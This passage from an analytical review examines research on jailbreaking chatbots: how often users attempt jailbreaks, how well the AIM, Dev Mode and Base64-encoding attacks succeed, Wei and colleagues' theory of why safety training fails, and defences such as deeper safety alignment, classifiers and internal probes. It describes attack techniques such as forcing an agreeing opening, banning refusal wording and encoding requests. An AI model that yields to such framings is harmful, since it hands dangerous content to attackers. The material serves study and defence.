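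Creo and colleagues measured complexity more directly. They assembled 2.2 million conversations and analysed a sample of about 104,000 with measures such as vocabulary, readability and how far the text could be compressed. Of 36 comparisons between ordinary conversations and successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks, 33 showed negligible differences. The other three showed small differences, the largest in length (effect size 0.20). A user's message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time. This agrees well with the weak correlation Yu and colleagues found.

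However, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. This method would count an exchange of insults but miss a politely worded jailbreak prompt. Their result is good evidence that toxic conversations are rarely elaborate, but weaker evidence for their broader claim that users have reached a limit on the complexity of their jailbreaks.

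### What could 92 volunteers do?

Yu and colleagues recruited the volunteers through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before. They rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and those at 5 or below became "novices" and the rest "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half had to work without AI. This is a 2 × 2 design, with 23 people in each of the four groups:

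| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 23 | 23 |
| **Experts** | 23 | 23 |

Everyone's task was to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They saw no example prompts, could try as often as they liked and could stop at any time. Yu and colleagues recorded each person's best score on the 0-to-3 scale and the sum of all their scores.

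Experts did better on both measures, although Yu and colleagues report no significance test for this. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing the harmful query directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and all of these attempts failed. Most experts imitated prompts they already knew. The paper reports 41 such experts, or 95.3%, but 41 of 46 is 89%.

Some novices never got past a refusal, but many did, and their ideas were more varied than the experts'. Several presented the request as a way to protect people, a pattern Yu and colleagues had not found in the 448 collected prompts. Everyone who tried this approach got at least one detailed response. Yu and colleagues suggest the novices were more inventive because they had seen fewer existing prompts.

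AI help made no significant difference to the best scores. Yu and colleagues report t = −1.4373 and p = 0.1159, although that t-value gives a p of about 0.15 for 92 people. Neither p-value is below their threshold of 0.1. They take the result as a sign that people can succeed without AI help, and the unaided groups' scores support this.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of AI help. With 46 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The reported t corresponds to a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, apparently in favour of the people with AI help. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the help could have been slightly harmful, useless or fairly valuable. In a separate test of full automation, Yu and colleagues had an AI system rewrite 766 prompts that had failed in the user study, and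 729 of them then succeeded.

The task limits what we can conclude from the volunteers' success. The models resisted misinformation queries least, and GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4. The same people might have failed with a request for malware. The volunteers were also young, with 64% aged 18 to 25 and nobody over 45, and few rated their expertise at 8 or above. Self-ratings are a rough guide to skill, though the two groups did behave differently.

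### How many users try it?

The volunteers had agreed to attempt a jailbreak, so their behavior doesn't show how common jailbreaking is. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 231 (25.5%) said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had first refused to give. Grosse and Ebert report about 28% because they divide by a smaller number of respondents. Only 351 people remembered a refusal, and about two thirds of them said they had tried to get around it.

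Respondents could choose more than one reason, and three were about equally common: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted particular information. Men were overrepresented among those who had tried a jailbreak, but age made no significant difference. It may therefore matter less than it seems that Yu and colleagues' sample was young, at least for who attempts a jailbreak.

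Grosse and Ebert's definition was broad enough to include somebody who merely rephrased a question after a refusal. One respondent had wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert also asked about attempts rather than successes. The share of users who had ever copied a jailbreak prompt from a forum is probably much smaller than a quarter.

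## Why does safety training fail, according to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt propose two reasons why a model that refuses a harmful query will answer the same query inside a jailbreak prompt. The first, competing objectives, is that the model's training to be helpful and fluent conflicts with its training to be safe. The second, mismatched generalization, is that the model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. They designed attacks based on both ideas and tested them in spring 2023. The strongest worked on most harmful queries with GPT-4 and with Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time.

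### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the formula that developers use in training. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022 that they describe as the basis for GPT-4. OpenAI published its formula in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). In simplified notation, training looks for the model with the highest value of

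**objective** = average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))] + γ × average of [log π(*z*)]

Here *x* is the user's message, *y* is the model's answer and *z* is a passage of ordinary text. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability that an earlier version assigns to it. β and γ are the weights on the second and third terms.

- **Reward, *r*(*x*, *y*):** a score from a separate model, which OpenAI trained on people's rankings of answers. Safety enters here, if the people ranking answers prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. For InstructGPT itself, OpenAI gave helpfulness priority during training, even where a request was potentially harmful.
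- **Drift penalty, β log(π / π₀):** a deduction that grows as the new model makes an answer more likely than the earlier version did. It keeps the model from chasing high scores that reflect flaws in the reward. Wei and colleagues write that OpenAI measured drift from the base model, but OpenAI measured it from a version already trained on examples of good answers.
- **Pretraining term, γ log π(*z*):** a bonus for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because the model had become worse at some standard language tests.

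Only the reward can favour refusing a request because it is unsafe. The drift penalty discourages the model from refusing requests that its earlier version would probably have answered. The pretraining term preserves patterns from ordinary text, in which someone who has just agreed to help usually goes on to help.

The effect of the drift penalty is easy to calculate without the pretraining term. The objective is then highest when the model's odds of refusing equal the earlier version's odds multiplied by e^(*a*/β), where *a* is the extra reward for refusing. In this invented example *a* is 3β, which raises the odds about twentyfold:

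| | Earlier version refuses | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare harmful query | 50% | 95% |
| Same query inside a jailbreak prompt | 1% | 17% |

The extra reward is the same in both rows, but in the second it is too small to overcome the earlier version's strong tendency to answer. Raising it to about 7.6β would bring the second row to 95% as well, but the model would probably refuse more harmless requests. So the formula explains how safety training can fail without implying that it must, which is a weaker conclusion than Wei and colleagues' suggestion that jailbreaks are inherent to how developers train models.

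One of their simplest attacks is to tell the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. They propose that the model follows the instruction because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions, and then continues in the same vein because a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening in ordinary text. Another attack forbids the usual wording of refusals, so that the model is more likely to begin an answer and then finish it. They see the same conflict between safety and the model's other training goals in DAN.

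### Mismatched generalization

In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous variety of text, including rare languages, computer code and odd formats. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and they are less varied. Wei and colleagues' explanation runs as follows:

1. Pretraining teaches the model to read some unusual form of text.
2. The model's training to follow instructions carries over to that form, even without examples of it.
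3. Safety training includes few or no harmful queries in that form, so the model does not learn to refuse them there.
4. The model understands the query and answers it.

Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a test with encoded queries, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 34% and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it generally could not follow encoded instructions. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable here.

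Such gaps in safety training can multiply as models improve. A model that handles 20 languages and 20 text formats can receive one query in 400 forms. A developer who adds safety examples for each language and each format separately covers only a small part of those 400 forms, and must rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

### How they tested the theory

Wei and colleagues compared 30 methods, including a control that sent the query unchanged. They built most of the others from one or both of the two ideas, and added the four prompts from Jailbreak Chat. They ran the methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 between 26 April and 6 May 2023, with one reply for each combination of method, query and model.

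The main test used 32 curated queries. Half were all the example harmful prompts that OpenAI's technical report gave from its evaluation of GPT-4, and half came from Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies had already looked for these weaknesses. A second, held-out set contained 317 queries that GPT-4 wrote, and Wei and colleagues did not look at it until they had collected the replies. They kept only queries that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly, and tried only the three best jailbreak methods on them.

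They labelled every reply by hand. "Good bot" meant a refusal, "bad bot" a harmful answer on the topic of the query, and "unclear" anything else, such as a reply to a misread question. Their success rate is the share of "bad bot" replies. The labels don't record whether an answer was accurate or detailed, so Souly and colleagues' objection about useless answers applies here too.

### What happened to the four community prompts?

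| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 75% | 97% | 0% |
| Dev Mode v2 | 53% | 78% | 0% |
| Dev Mode with Rant | 50% | 97% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| No jailbreak prompt | 3% | 3% | 0% |

*Success rates on the 32 curated queries in spring 2023, by the rule of Wei and colleagues.*

Only one method, a combination of several techniques, was more successful than AIM on GPT-4. AIM did slightly better on the held-out queries (86%). Evil Confidant failed on GPT-4 as a user's message, but succeeded on 53% of queries when the same text was in the system prompt, where a developer sets general instructions for the model. This fits the idea of competing objectives if GPT-4 had learned to give system instructions more weight, but Wei and colleagues did not test that explanation.

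Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack had a success rate of zero on Claude, but their results show that Dev Mode with Rant succeeded on three of 32 queries (9%). That prompt should count as a role-play attack, because they describe all four community prompts as centring on role play. They also write that Claude refused even a harmless control question under these attacks, but their detailed results show that it failed to answer under AIM and Evil Confidant and did answer under both Dev Mode prompts.

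These are small errors, and Claude resisted role play much better than the other two models. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Claude's failure on the harmless question suggests that it had learned to reject some of the prompts themselves, regardless of the query they contained. That training did little against other kinds of attack, the best of which succeeded on 84% of the curated queries.

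### What does the "adaptive" figure measure?

Wei and colleagues report that an "adaptive attack" succeeded on 100% of the curated queries with all three models, and on 96% of the held-out queries with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. They counted a query as broken if any method on a fixed list worked, so the attacker did not adjust each message after reading the last reply, as the name might suggest. The list had 28 methods for the curated queries and only three for the held-out ones.

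Weak methods can produce a very high figure under this rule. If 28 methods each worked on a random 15% of queries, at least one would work on 1 − 0.85²⁸, or 99%, of them. The figure is a fair estimate of what a patient attacker, who needs only one success, could do by trying the whole list, but it is a poor guide to how well any single prompt works. On the curated queries, the best single method reached 94% with GPT-4, and AIM contributed nothing to the 100% for Claude.

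### Do the experiments support the explanation?

To check their reasoning about competing objectives, Wei and colleagues altered two of their attacks. Replacing the phrase of agreement with a neutral greeting cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%, a difference of about five queries. Reversing the rules about refusal wording cut it from 25% to zero. On Claude, the second change cut the rate from 16% to zero, but the first made no difference because neither version of that attack ever worked.

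These comparisons show that wording affects how well an attack works, but they don't show that conflicting training objectives are the reason, because Wei and colleagues tested every version of an attack on the same finished models. To test the cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different objectives or safety examples and compare their failures. Wei and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's private models. They concede that they have only "indirect confirmation" and call for work on open models.

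The two causes are also hard to tell apart. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) redefines both in terms of training data. Competing objectives becomes the region where answers are both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalization becomes the region of pretraining that safety examples don't reach. The paper adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions where safety examples exist but are too sparse to withstand small changes in the input. It includes no experiments. It sorts attacks that force an answer to begin with agreement under mismatched generalization, whereas Wei and colleagues explain their own, very similar attack by competing objectives. *Guarding the Guardrails* uses mismatched generalization more narrowly, to explain only one of its seven attack families, encoding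 and obfuscation.

### What happens when researchers change the training?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, came closer to a causal test. They compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens, or short pieces of text, of an answer. A version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that had no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a standard phrase of refusal, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. When they instead gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

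They then retrained the safety-trained model on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The 42.1% fell to 2.8%, and the success rate of an attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model became only slightly less useful on ordinary tasks. None of the attacks in this test was a jailbreak prompt written by a user, so the size of the improvement may differ for AIM or DAN.

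This supports the second step in Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, that a model tends to continue an answer once it has begun. But it counts against their view that the root cause is probably the objective rather than the data, because Qi and colleagues repaired much of the weakness by adding examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which safety training normally lacks. People don't naturally write such answers, and a model that nearly always refuses at once rarely produces one to learn from. This gap in coverage is much closer to mismatched generalization than to competing objectives.

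Measurements of activity inside models better support keeping two causes. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two patterns of internal activity in open models, one associated with recognising harm and one with refusing. A DAN prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active, as competing objectives would predict. When an attack hid the request in computer code, both signals were weak, as mismatched generalization would predict. A third attack, which rewrote requests automatically, weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. This result fits neither cause neatly. Chua and colleagues do not present their study as a test of Wei's theory, so the match is an inference.

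They also trained Llama 3.1 to link the two signals, so that recognising harm would lead to refusal. This cut the success rate of persuasively reworded requests from 65.5% to 1%, but that of the code attack only from 35% to 29%. Because the training relies on the model recognising harm, it should help least when the model does not recognise it.

Researchers disagree about how many mechanisms make jailbreaks work. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) analysed 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods and found that internal signs of success in one family of attacks did not predict success in others. *JailbreakLens* (2024) examined seven methods on five models and found consistent patterns across attack types. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) offers a simpler diagnosis that covers both of Wei's causes: a new framing changes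 the model's response to the same harmful request. Its remedy is to train the model to refuse the framed request as it does the direct one.

Chance also plays a part that Wei and colleagues did not consider. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to base models from 75 pretraining runs, which covered 25 mixtures of data with three random starting points each. They trained two copies from each run, 150 small models in all, and compared which jailbreaks worked on them:

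| Two models share | Correlation of their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Even unrelated models failed on broadly similar prompts, which is consistent with general causes such as Wei's. But the choice of pretraining data barely affected which prompts worked, while repeating the run with the same data noticeably changed which ones did. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of comparisons. The data had more effect on how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation. Wei's two causes may therefore explain why certain kinds of attack work, but they are unlikely to explain why one prompt works better than a similar one on a particular model. These models were tiny by commercial standards, and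 larger ones may behave differently.

### Can scale alone solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would not fix either cause. Their tests gave mixed results, with GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to encoded queries but less vulnerable to all four community prompts. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 extensive safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

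Chua and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between two sizes of Llama 3.1. Before the extra training, the code attack succeeded 35.0% of the time on the smaller model and 68.8% on the larger one. They conclude that larger models comply more because they understand such prompts better. Recent commercial models resist publicly known jailbreaks much better than 2023 models did, but their developers also changed the safety training, so the improvement isn't evidence that scale alone was enough.

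The prediction has held up so far, but a related suggestion looks less well supported. Wei and colleagues thought developers might have to build human values into pretraining to fully resolve competing objectives. Qi's and Chua's teams greatly reduced jailbreaks by retraining finished models, but neither team eliminated them, and Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

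Some developers now train models to reason about a request before answering it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and trains a model to write an assessment first, so that the training affects the whole assessment instead of only the first few tokens. In a small study, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that an open model from OpenAI with reasoning-based safety training still failed on attacks that the training did not seem to cover. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on another safety-trained reasoning model, scores resistance to Wei's two failure modes separately, so developers can at least see whether a remedy for one also affects the other.

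### Do safeguards need to match the model?

Wei and colleagues also proposed safety-capability parity, the principle that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They argue that a filter unable to read Base64 can't recognise a harmful request or answer written in it. They don't define sophistication. It could mean that a filter needs the same general ability as the model, or only that it must understand every form of text the model can use.

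Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, suggest that the second reading is more accurate. Anthropic tested the first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), against thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports robust protection against universal jailbreaks, with few enough false alarms and low enough computing costs for public use. The newer system checks each answer together with the conversation around it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save money, it uses expensive checks only on material that an earlier stage has flagged. This means that not every check has the model's full ability, and an attack that the earlier stage does not flag never reaches the stronger one.

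The system also uses probes, small detectors that read the protected model's internal activity. In principle, a probe avoids the parity problem because it can use the model's own interpretation of the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so a probe may catch an answer that the model failed to refuse at the start.

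*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 detectors with the models' own refusals on reworded requests, at equal false-alarm rates. Only detectors whose signal was tied to the model's decision whether to refuse, rather than to harm alone, did better than the refusals. Persuasively framed requests were a particular weakness. On each of three open models, hundreds of them got an answer and passed both an internal probe and Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.
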